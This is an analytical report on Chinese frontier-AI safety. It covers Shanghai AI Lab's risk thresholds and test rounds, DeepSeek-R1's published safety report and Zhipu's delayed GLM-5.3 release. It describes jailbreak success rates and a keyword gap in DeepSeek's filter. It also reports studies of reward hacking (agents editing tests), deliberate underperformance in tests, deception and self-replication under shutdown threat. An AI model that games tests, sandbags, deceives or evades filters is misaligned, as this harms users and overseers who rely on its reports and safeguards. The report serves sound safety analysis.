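The first round covered models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges and building a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Fixing errors in biology lab protocols; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | The lab couldn't rule out that most models were yellow |
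| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most models were yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming in tests on purpose | Most were green, but certain reasoning models were yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
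| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine and running there without supervision | Most were green, but certain reasoning models were yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to defraud people | No zone given |

The lab gave no zone for collusion because it considered a model's capability alone too little to go on.

These are real frontier-safety tests, and the lab applied the same ones to Chinese and Western models. It also used foreign tools. For example, it measured general skill at multi-step tasks with Inspect, open-source software from UK AISI. AI Frontiers describes the lab's evaluations as building on global best practices, which seems fair.

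The lab's test for uncontrolled AI research measured whether a model hides its real goal from its developers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), automated AI research is one of the three risks that the main frontier companies track, along with cyber and biological risks. The main worry there is how much of the work of building AI a model could do without people. The green result is therefore mildly reassuring about deception, but it is little evidence of whether any of these models could speed up AI research.

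The biological and chemical result is closer to inconclusive than to yellow. The lab said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before it could claim more. Its tests of hazardous knowledge also measured how often models refused to answer. Those refusals offer little reassurance about the eight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, because all eight had open weights, which let users remove the refusals.

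The lab also reported that newer models were gradually getting worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. If safety had been keeping pace with capability, as the 45° principle requires, those scores should have been rising. The lab's own evidence therefore suggests that safety was falling behind capability across the industry in these three areas.

It's hard to say how far below, because the lab's capability scale has no fixed units. The lab rescales every benchmark so that the weakest model in the batch gets zero and the strongest gets one. On GAIA, a test of practical assistant tasks such as web research, the scores ran from 4.9 to 61.2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3, which becomes:

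(50.3 − 4.9) ÷ (61.2 − 4.9) ≈ 0.81

If the lab then added a stronger model that scored 90, R1's figure would fall to about 0.53, although R1 hadn't changed. This kind of scale can rank models within one batch, but it can't show whether the industry has moved up the diagonal between batches, because the units change each time.

### What version 1.5 added

The lab published a second round of tests, version 1.5, in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports tests of 13 models that were available by the end of January. Eight were Chinese, from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. The first round had covered only two of the seven Chinese companies that matter most here, and the second covered all of them except DeepSeek. The five Western models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

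The researchers updated five of the seven areas:

- On cyber offence, they added 17 complex scenarios to their test of autonomous attacks, which now has 32 environments. In the capture-the-flag challenges, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. When a first attempt failed, they typically couldn't find the mistake or change their approach.
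- On persuasion, they found newer reasoning models much better than earlier ones at changing another model's opinion. They also tried out a training method that makes models harder to persuade, which reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming general ability.
- On deception, they found that a little bad training data goes a long way. When 1–5% of the examples used to fine-tune a model were flawed, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Reducing the share of bad examples made it only marginally more honest.
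- On uncontrolled AI research, they looked at agents that store memories and build their own tools. Some picked up unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Agents that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, didn't seem to become less safe.
- On self-replication, they added a scenario in which the model is under constant threat of being shut down, to see whether it would try to copy itself to survive.

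This round is a better study of how models go wrong than the first, and it tests some remedies. The deception result matters especially for open-weight models, because outsiders often fine-tune them on data they may not have checked closely.

The second round is weaker, though, as a check against thresholds. In July 2025 the lab summarised its results by zone. Liu and colleagues don't place the 13 new models in zones in their summary, so a reader can't easily tell whether any had crossed a yellow line that earlier models had not. They also didn't update the biological and chemical tests, even though the lab had been least sure of its answer in that area.

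Both rounds of testing are also dated. The ceiling that Liu and colleagues found in hacking ability applies to models from January 2026 or earlier. They didn't test Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, which government testers examined later that year.

### Whether anyone has to follow it

A published threshold matters most when a developer uses it to make decisions. Western companies' frameworks are rules for their own models, but the lab's framework is advice for developers in general. If DeepSeek released a model that the lab had put in the red zone, it would not be breaking a promise.

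The lab trains its own models, so it could have shown how the rules work in practice. At the conference where it announced the framework, it also announced SafeWork-R1, a model it said it had made safer with reinforcement learning. But neither SafeWork-R1 nor any InternLM model is among the 31 models in the two rounds, so the rounds contain no example of the lab placing one of its own models in a zone and deciding on its release accordingly. Size doesn't explain the omission, since the first round included a Qwen model with only seven billion parameters. The lab may simply have preferred models that more people use.

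Companies showed little sign of adopting the framework in its first year. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework of any kind at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. A Tsinghua University page credits the lab's first test report to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and claims that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work. It doesn't name the institutions or mention companies.

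That changed in November 2026, when Zhipu and Concordia AI published a companion to the second edition of the framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adopts the lab's red and yellow lines and adapts the six stages to open-weight models. Three of the eight contributors work at Zhipu. This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese company putting its name to specific thresholds for severe risks.

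The companion partly delivers what Zhipu promised in Seoul, 21 months after the deadline. It includes thresholds taken from the lab and a rule that developers suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a red line. But it isn't a company policy. Tse and colleagues write about what "developers should" do and never commit Zhipu to doing it. For the red zone, they mention restrictions on development but spell out only the suspension of release, while the Seoul rule clearly covers both development and release.

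Tse and colleagues do cite one of Zhipu's own decisions as an example, the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company gave vetted security partners access first and published the weights last. The release came a month after the second edition of the framework and three months before the companion, so the lab's thresholds may have influenced it, though Tse and colleagues don't claim that they did.

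The framework could also reach companies through national standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou chairs a group on AI safety within China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. At its first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If the committee turned the lab's thresholds into a standard, companies would have a stronger reason to use them.

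### How well the thresholds hold up

The framework's biggest practical weakness is that it suits models that stay on the developer's servers. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the second edition's safeguards for yellow models all depend on the developer controlling access to the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.

The framework calls for controlled release of yellow models, but this was already impossible for some of the models in the lab's first results. Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights, and the other five were proprietary. If "most" were yellow for persuasion, at least ten were, so anyone could already download at least five of the yellow models.

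The companion is partly a reply to this. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers:

- set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for models behind an online service
- test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make by fine-tuning the model
- filter hazardous material out of the training data, because users can't easily bring back an ability that the model never learned
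- hold back the weights of a yellow model, and give access in stages or only to approved users.

This advice is sensible. The lab's earlier tests ran DeepSeek's models through an online service, so they couldn't show what an attacker could do after fine-tuning the weights. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests like these give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and DeepSeek-R1's green result for cyber offence should be read as such a bound.

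However, the companion doesn't say how much lower the thresholds should be. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgment that weighs environment, threat source and capability against "societal resilience", a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. The same model could then be acceptable in a society with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without. This is reasonable in theory, but people everywhere can download the weights on the day of release, so a developer would have to decide whose defences to count. Two developers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and outsiders would struggle to show that either had broken the rules.

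Western thresholds have some of the same problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to turn companies' differing thresholds into numbers an auditor could check, but it can't produce a defensible number for biological risk because important evidence is missing. The lab's uncertainty about biology is therefore not a uniquely Chinese failing, and admitting it was better than declaring the models safe.

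*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers from Oxford, MIT, Concordia AI and elsewhere, raises a more basic objection. Traditional safety work judges a risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The paper notes that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which measure what a model can do but not how often harm would follow. The lab's three-part analysis partly answers this objection by making testers describe the attacker and the setting, but the lab still has no figure for how likely an attack is.

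The same paper criticises developers for measuring "marginal risk", the extra danger that a model adds, against inconsistent baselines. This matters for Chinese companies because the companion bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds those needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one "well below the frontier" needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance.

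A developer that trails by half a year could use this to justify lighter testing with each new release, even as its models became more dangerous in absolute terms. The red lines should limit this because they stay fixed as the frontier advances, but a developer that tests lightly may not notice that it has crossed one. Tse and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and recommend that developers periodically check whether the release threshold should change.

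## Reading the safety report in DeepSeek-R1's Nature paper

Shanghai AI Lab published frontier-risk tests of DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025. DeepSeek published its own safety report on the model two months later, and almost all of it is about content safety. It is also unusually frank. When DeepSeek tested R1 without its online service's filter, which doesn't come with the downloadable weights, the model gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get answers a model would normally refuse to give).

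### From release to peer review

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, along with a preprint on how it had trained the model. That September, Nature published a revised version of the preprint as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company responded to reviewers' comments by clarifying several points, including the model's safety and the kinds of data used to train it. The safety report is section 4.3 of the paper's supplementary information.

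The reviewers therefore probably deserve some of the credit. Without their comments, DeepSeek might have published less about R1's safety, or nothing.

The published comparisons came too late to influence R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, and copied several benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April. DeepSeek describes its in-house questions as a way to monitor the model's safety, so it may have run some of them before the release. But the safety report contains no results from before the release and no score that R1 had to reach first. By the time the paper appeared, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

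### How the risk control system works

DeepSeek calls the filter around its online service a risk control system. It works in two steps:

1. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often come up in unsafe conversations. If it finds a match, it flags the exchange.
2. The system sends the flagged exchange to DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base as R1, along with eleven safety standards. V3 analyses R1's answer and lists any standards that it breaks. The system uses this review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

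The standards are a good guide to what DeepSeek means by safety. DeepSeek instructs V3 to act as "a content safety manager for artificial intelligence". The standards forbid insults, pornography, false medical advice and invented bank card numbers. They also forbid predicting an earthquake or a stock market crash within the next six months, and explaining how to get around network restrictions. Another standard requires answers to comply with local laws and policies. Only one of the eleven mentions making weapons, controlled biochemicals or hacking, and it also covers gambling and drug use.

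The filter's main weakness is that V3 reviews an exchange only if the user's message contains a listed keyword. A request for a working attack might contain none if it is worded as neutrally as the ExploitBench tasks. The safety report includes DeepSeek's instructions to V3 but not the keyword list, so outsiders can't tell how many such requests would go unreviewed.

### The in-house questions

DeepSeek's main test is a set of questions it wrote itself. They cover 28 subjects in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, other harmful behaviour, and ethical problems in family, marriage, school and work. For each subject, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total.

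GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the answers into three groups. Answers that broke ethical or safety standards counted as unsafe, and those that responded to the question and pointed out the risks counted as safe. Anything else counted as a refusal, whether it came from the model or the filter. DeepSeek compared a sample of these judgments with human ones and found that they agreed more than 95% of the time.

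DeepSeek also put the questions inside jailbreak prompts. The table gives both sets of results as percentages of all answers. DeepSeek reports the unsafe and refused shares, and the safe share is the remainder.

| Model | Direct: unsafe | Direct: refused | Direct: safe | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: refused | Jailbreak: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
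| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |

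With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the direct questions, slightly fewer than o1 or Claude. The difference between R1 and Claude is about 25 answers, and GPT-4o may have misjudged more than that. It is fairest to call the three models tied, and DeepSeek also puts them in the same tier.

Without the filter, R1 gave about 282 unsafe answers, more than any other model in the table. The filter reduced the unsafe share by 16.7 percentage points but raised refusals by 21.7 points, so it seems to have also blocked some safe answers, about 5% of the total.

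DeepSeek's claim that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour is misleading because it doesn't say which version of R1 it describes, and it holds only for the version with the filter. With the filter, 6.6% of R1's answers to these questions were unsafe, compared with 14.1% for Claude and 12.3% for o1. Without it, 28.9% were unsafe, the worst result of any model tested. These questions cover cybercrime, violence and threats to national security, so they are the part of the test closest to frontier safety.

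### The jailbreak results

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with its own questions. Without the filter, R1's share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the filter, it fell from 8.5% to 4.3%, perhaps because the jailbreak text contained words on the filter's keyword list.

The filter achieved this almost entirely by refusing. The filtered service refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts and gave a safe, informative answer to only about 8%. But only 12.2% of R1's answers were safe without the filter, so there were few safe answers to block. By contrast, more than half of V3's answers under jailbreaks were safe, with or without the filter.

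Whether so many refusals are a fault depends on what the user asked. DeepSeek prefers a safe answer to a refusal because a safe answer can warn the user about the risk. That makes sense for a question about cheating at school or a difficult marriage, but a developer should want a request for help with a nerve agent to be refused. It is more worrying that R1 on its own refused only 1.9% of jailbreak prompts, which shows how little of the protection came from the model.

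R1 was also much easier to jailbreak than V3, even though DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1's extra reasoning training may have weakened its safety training, but the two models' training differed in several ways and DeepSeek didn't isolate the cause. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, yet only 12.1% of its answers were unsafe under jailbreaks. DeepSeek tested o1 with whatever filters OpenAI had put around it, so we can't tell how well o1 would have done without them.

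DeepSeek's number is high, but outside evidence makes it believable. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak.

### The public benchmarks

DeepSeek also reported results on six public benchmarks and concluded from them that R1 has "comparable safety performance" to other frontier models. Five of the six mainly cover discrimination, abuse, self-harm, scams, privacy and similar harms, and one of those five also tests whether a model refuses harmless questions. Every model scored above 86% on all five.

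The sixth, HarmBench, separates the models much better:

| Model | HarmBench score | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 35.0 | 85.9 |

Higher scores are better. R1's average with the filter supports the claim that it is comparable, but its average without the filter is the lowest in the table. Averaging also hides how far R1 fell on HarmBench, because a drop of 54.3 points on one of six benchmarks lowers the average by only about nine.

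DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This can explain only part of the result. HarmBench's standard set has 400 text requests, of which 100 are about copyright. If DeepSeek used that set, R1 would have lost 25 points by failing every copyright request, but it lost 65. HarmBench also has requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons, but DeepSeek doesn't give a breakdown by subject that would show how R1 handled them.

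R1's written reasoning was another source of unsafe text. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek scored it with that reasoning included and with it hidden. Without the filter, hiding the reasoning raised R1's HarmBench score from 35.0 to 58.0, so in many cases the final answer was acceptable but the reasoning was not. Hiding the reasoning might help on DeepSeek's own website, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can read all of it.

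### Safety in 50 languages

To see whether R1 was less safe in other languages, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 of them. It translated the whole set for widely used languages and a sample for the rest, which gave 9,330 questions. An answer earned five points if it was safe, four if it was a refusal and none if it was unsafe.

R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, while Claude scored 88.3%. DeepSeek claims that its filtered service has reached the state of the art in multilingual safety, which is a little generous, since both of its filtered models scored slightly below Claude.

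The scoring makes the unfiltered result look better than it is. A model that refused every question would score 80%, which is higher than R1 scored without the filter. DeepSeek nevertheless says that people who use the downloaded version get "a moderate level of safety standard".

DeepSeek's claim that R1 has no obvious weak language is better supported. The model's lowest unfiltered score was 66.8%, in Vietnamese, while GPT-4o scored 51.0% in Tibetan. By the same scoring, R1's unfiltered answers to the original Chinese and English questions would score about 74%, almost the same as its average in the multilingual test, so R1 seems to be about equally unsafe in most languages.

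### Why the unfiltered figures matter

DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a filter like its own. A bank that uses R1 to answer customers has good reason to do so, but DeepSeek cannot require it, and someone who wants help with a crime will not add one. The relevant figures for the released weights are therefore those measured without the filter, 25.2% and 85.9%. Even these apply only to the model as DeepSeek trained it, and users can retrain it to refuse less.

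Comparing R1 without a filter to Western models with theirs is a reasonable comparison of what a malicious user can get, because such a user can remove DeepSeek's filter by downloading R1 but can't remove Anthropic's. It is not a fair test of how well each company trained its model.

DeepSeek blames part of the problem on people running open models without a filter. It writes that this makes jailbreaks a more severe problem for open models, including its own and Alibaba's Qwen, than for closed ones. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) repeated the claim that open-source systems are particularly vulnerable, and tech360.tv called both R1 and Qwen2.5 highly vulnerable.

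DeepSeek's own numbers don't support this very well. Under jailbreaks, 29.7% of Qwen's answers were unsafe, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 30.4%. If DeepSeek tested Qwen through Alibaba's online service, a filter there may have lowered Qwen's rate, but the safety report doesn't settle this. On these figures, R1 was the exception, and a developer can release a model's weights without making it as easy to jailbreak as R1.

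The 85.9% figure also doesn't measure how dangerous the unsafe answers were. GPT-4o judged only whether each answer was acceptable, so an insulting joke and a usable recipe for a poison would each count as one unsafe answer.

### What DeepSeek did not test

The safety report contains no dangerous-capability evaluations. Shanghai AI Lab's list of risk areas in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* is a useful comparison because the lab had already applied it to R1.

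| Risk area | What DeepSeek tested | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Whether R1 gave safe answers to 40 questions on cybercrime | Whether R1 could find a software flaw or build a working attack |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Whether R1 refused harmful requests, possibly including some about weapons | Whether R1's help would let someone make a weapon they otherwise couldn't |
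| Persuasion | Whether R1 gave safe answers to questions on psychological harm, such as manipulation | Whether R1 could change people's opinions |
| Deception | Nothing | Whether R1 would lie to its users or hide its abilities in a test |
| Autonomy | Nothing | Whether R1 could copy itself, or work for long periods without people |

The in-house set has 40 questions on cybercrime, less than 4% of the total and the same number as on cults and superstition. DeepSeek's list of subjects includes deception, but as something a user might do to another person, and DeepSeek never tested whether R1 itself would deceive anyone.

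R1's other results were a good reason to look further. Elsewhere in the same supplement, DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 89.8% on a set of hard chemistry questions, up from 80.1% for V3. In programming contests, R1 beat about 96% of human competitors, compared with about 59% for V3. Better chemistry and programming don't make a model dangerous on their own, but they are close to what a weapons or cyber evaluation would measure. DeepSeek presents these gains as achievements and doesn't examine in the safety report whether they also made R1 more useful to an attacker.

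The safety report therefore mostly covers content safety, with some tests of whether R1 refuses to help criminals. DeepSeek itself calls its 28 subjects "content safety challenges". Anthropic had reported dangerous-capability tests for Claude 3 eighteen months earlier, and DeepSeek's report did little to close that part of the gap.

### The case for the report, and its critics

DeepSeek's progress was still considerable. The company reported no safety benchmark results for DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. A year later, it published about eleven pages of them, including some in which its best-known model looked worse than every competitor it had chosen for comparison. It described unfiltered R1 as "relatively unsafe" and told other developers not to run it without protection. DeepSeek could have reported only the filtered results, which suggests that good publicity was not its only aim.

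R1 also went through outside peer review, which other developers have mostly avoided. Scientific American reports that it is thought to be the first major language model to pass. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, called this "a very welcome precedent". He said it is very hard to tell whether AI systems pose risks unless companies share much of this process publicly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thinks other companies should do the same.

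Security Boulevard goes further and calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. This is slightly misleading about Western developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing safety results for years, usually alongside the model. Journal review adds credibility, but it is slow. A user deciding whether to download R1 in February 2025 would have learned more from a rough report on the day of release than from a reviewed one in September.

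Peer review also doesn't mean that anyone repeated the tests. DeepSeek wrote the in-house questions and GPT-4o's scoring instructions, and ran the models itself. But the scores for four of the six public benchmarks came from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford.

A researcher in AI governance later published a critical commentary on the paper in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and explained the criticisms in the blog post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (2026). The researcher calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all of it is static. The questions and jailbreaks stay fixed, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal, change the wording and try again. This objection is fair and suggests that the filter's 4.3% is too optimistic. It matters less for unfiltered R1, which already failed the static test badly.

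The critic also complains that DeepSeek doesn't discuss who is responsible when R1 produces harmful content. This question is especially difficult for open-weight models. DeepSeek advises developers to add a filter, but if a developer ignores the advice and someone gets hurt, the safety report doesn't help decide whether DeepSeek or the developer is responsible.

Another complaint is that DeepSeek discloses too little about its training data. In the supplement, DeepSeek describes the base model's data as web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes a statement from DeepSeek that it licenses data from outside providers. Outsiders can't tell from either description whether DeepSeek removed hazardous biology or chemistry before training. This matters because such filtering still helps after the weights are public.

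The critic wants independent audits and standard forms for documenting data. Both would help, but an auditor who only repeated DeepSeek's tests would learn nothing about weapons, offensive cyber skill or autonomy. These are the tests' most important omission for frontier safety, and the critic's blog post doesn't mention it.

### DeepSeek's later work on reward hacking

DeepSeek has since published research on reward hacking, a problem closer to loss of control. A model hacks its reward when it scores well in training without doing the task its developers intended. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

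The R1 supplement already had a short section on reward hacking. In September 2026, DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) reported on a new paper by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and colleagues, who had found that AI agents were learning to exploit loopholes instead of solving problems as intended. The paper is apparently Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, which describes DeepSeek's system of sandboxes for training agents. These are isolated computing environments where agents can run programs without affecting anything outside. In its newsletter that October, Concordia AI discussed how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking.

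Outside researchers measured the same problem in DeepSeek's earlier models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares V3 with R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. On the same tasks in the same environment, V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models' later training differed in more than one way, so the comparison can't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

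Western models show the same pattern. The rate was higher for o1 (6.8%) than for GPT-4o (0.9%), and higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.6%) than for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.8%). R1-Zero had a higher rate than any of these, but it was a research model, and DeepSeek gave R1 further training before offering it to the public.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to frontier safety than most of the R1 safety report, because it deals with a model that pursues something its developers didn't want. But it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek is concerned about severe risks, because any company that sells coding agents has a commercial reason to stop them from cheating in training. An agent that cheats learns less about the real task. Publishing the finding still helps other developers, who can look for the same loopholes in their own training.

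The work also does nothing about jailbreaks, to which DeepSeek's later models are still vulnerable. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that an old, publicly known jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Reports of unpublished frontier tests

DeepSeek may have done more safety evaluation than it has published. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation of its models. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao write that the evaluation covered risks to public safety and social stability, but that details of its scope and timing are unavailable.

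A post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, citing one person familiar with the matter, adds that the tests focused on self-replication and offensive cyber skill. If this is right, DeepSeek has privately tested for two of the risks missing from its Nature paper. But MEXC is a weak source for a detail that Chang and Hsiao could not give, and neither account names the models or reports the results.

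The story is plausible, because DeepSeek has skilled researchers and Shanghai AI Lab had already shown how to run such tests on R1. If it is true, the safety report lacks frontier tests at least partly because DeepSeek chose not to publish them. Users and governments would still be little better off, since they can't rely on tests they haven't seen.

Fang Liang, an expert quoted by tech360.tv, thinks the recognition R1 received could encourage other Chinese companies to be more open about safety, as long as they want to publish in leading journals. But this incentive is limited, because journal reviewers can ask for safety results only when a company submits a paper, and DeepSeek had released R1 months before its paper appeared in Nature.

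## Checking whether safety concerns changed what companies released in 2026

Two Chinese companies changed a release in 2026, citing the risk of cyberattacks. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. Moonshot's change is better documented because the company reported a score with and without the change. Neither company named a score that would have stopped the release.

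### What a delay costs

A company usually gives something up when it holds back a model, and developers of open-weight models mainly give up users. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* recounts that Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and that the response was so poor that it decided to open the weights of later ones. Open weights also help a company that is short of chips, because other firms can serve the users it can't. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups during the rush for Kimi K3.

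Some delays cost a company very little money, though, because it can sell access to the model without competition from other hosts while it holds back the weights. That advantage disappears quickly once the weights are out. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, counted seven providers already selling the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

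Five questions help to show whether a safety concern really changed a release:

1. Who made the decision, and could a safety team have blocked the release?
2. Which test result prompted it?
3. What threshold did the company compare the result with?
4. What did the company change during the delay?
5. Did the model it finally released differ from the one it had held back?

If a company can answer only the first two, it may simply have released the same model later.

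### Why Zhipu held back GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the company's launch post, which said the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks". Selected security partners would evaluate it in controlled settings first, and everyone else would get full access two weeks later. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai, said when the weights came out that the company had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber ability, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). These statements present the delay as Zhipu's own choice but don't show who inside the company made it.

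The test results are much clearer. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, has scores on three cyber benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and trigger known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Build working attacks (869 tasks) | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 70 tasks | 247 tasks |

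GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Fable 5 at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. But its largest gains over GLM-5.2 were in exploiting flaws, which is the more dangerous skill.

Zhipu writes in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from post-training, the extra training that a developer gives a finished base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* distinguishes the improvement in finding flaws, which Zhipu wanted, from the jump in building attacks, which went beyond what it had intended.

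Zhipu gives no risk threshold in the model card. Its phrase "faster than we expected" refers to a forecast that outsiders haven't seen, and a surprising result isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, without a similar safety delay, but held back GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%. If the ExploitBench score was the reason, Zhipu's threshold for concern probably lay somewhere between those two scores. Other developers can't apply a rule that vague, and nobody can check whether Zhipu applies it to its next model.

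### What changed before the weights came out

Outsiders tested the model, including researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). The work uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and Zhipu opened a public site to record them. This helps defenders repair the software. It is also good evidence of the model's skill, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help an attacker. Zhipu published the figures on launch day, so the work behind them can't have been a result of the two-week delay.

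Zhipu also added safeguards. Times Now's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) mentions systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Zhipu's servers, so only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Zhipu acknowledged on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model once they had downloaded it.

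The model card contains no safety-test results, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 refused malicious requests more often after the two-week delay than before. The capability scores for CyberGym and ExploitBench are the same as those Zhipu announced on 14 August, so there is no sign that Zhipu made the model less able to carry out cyberattacks. KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, concludes in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

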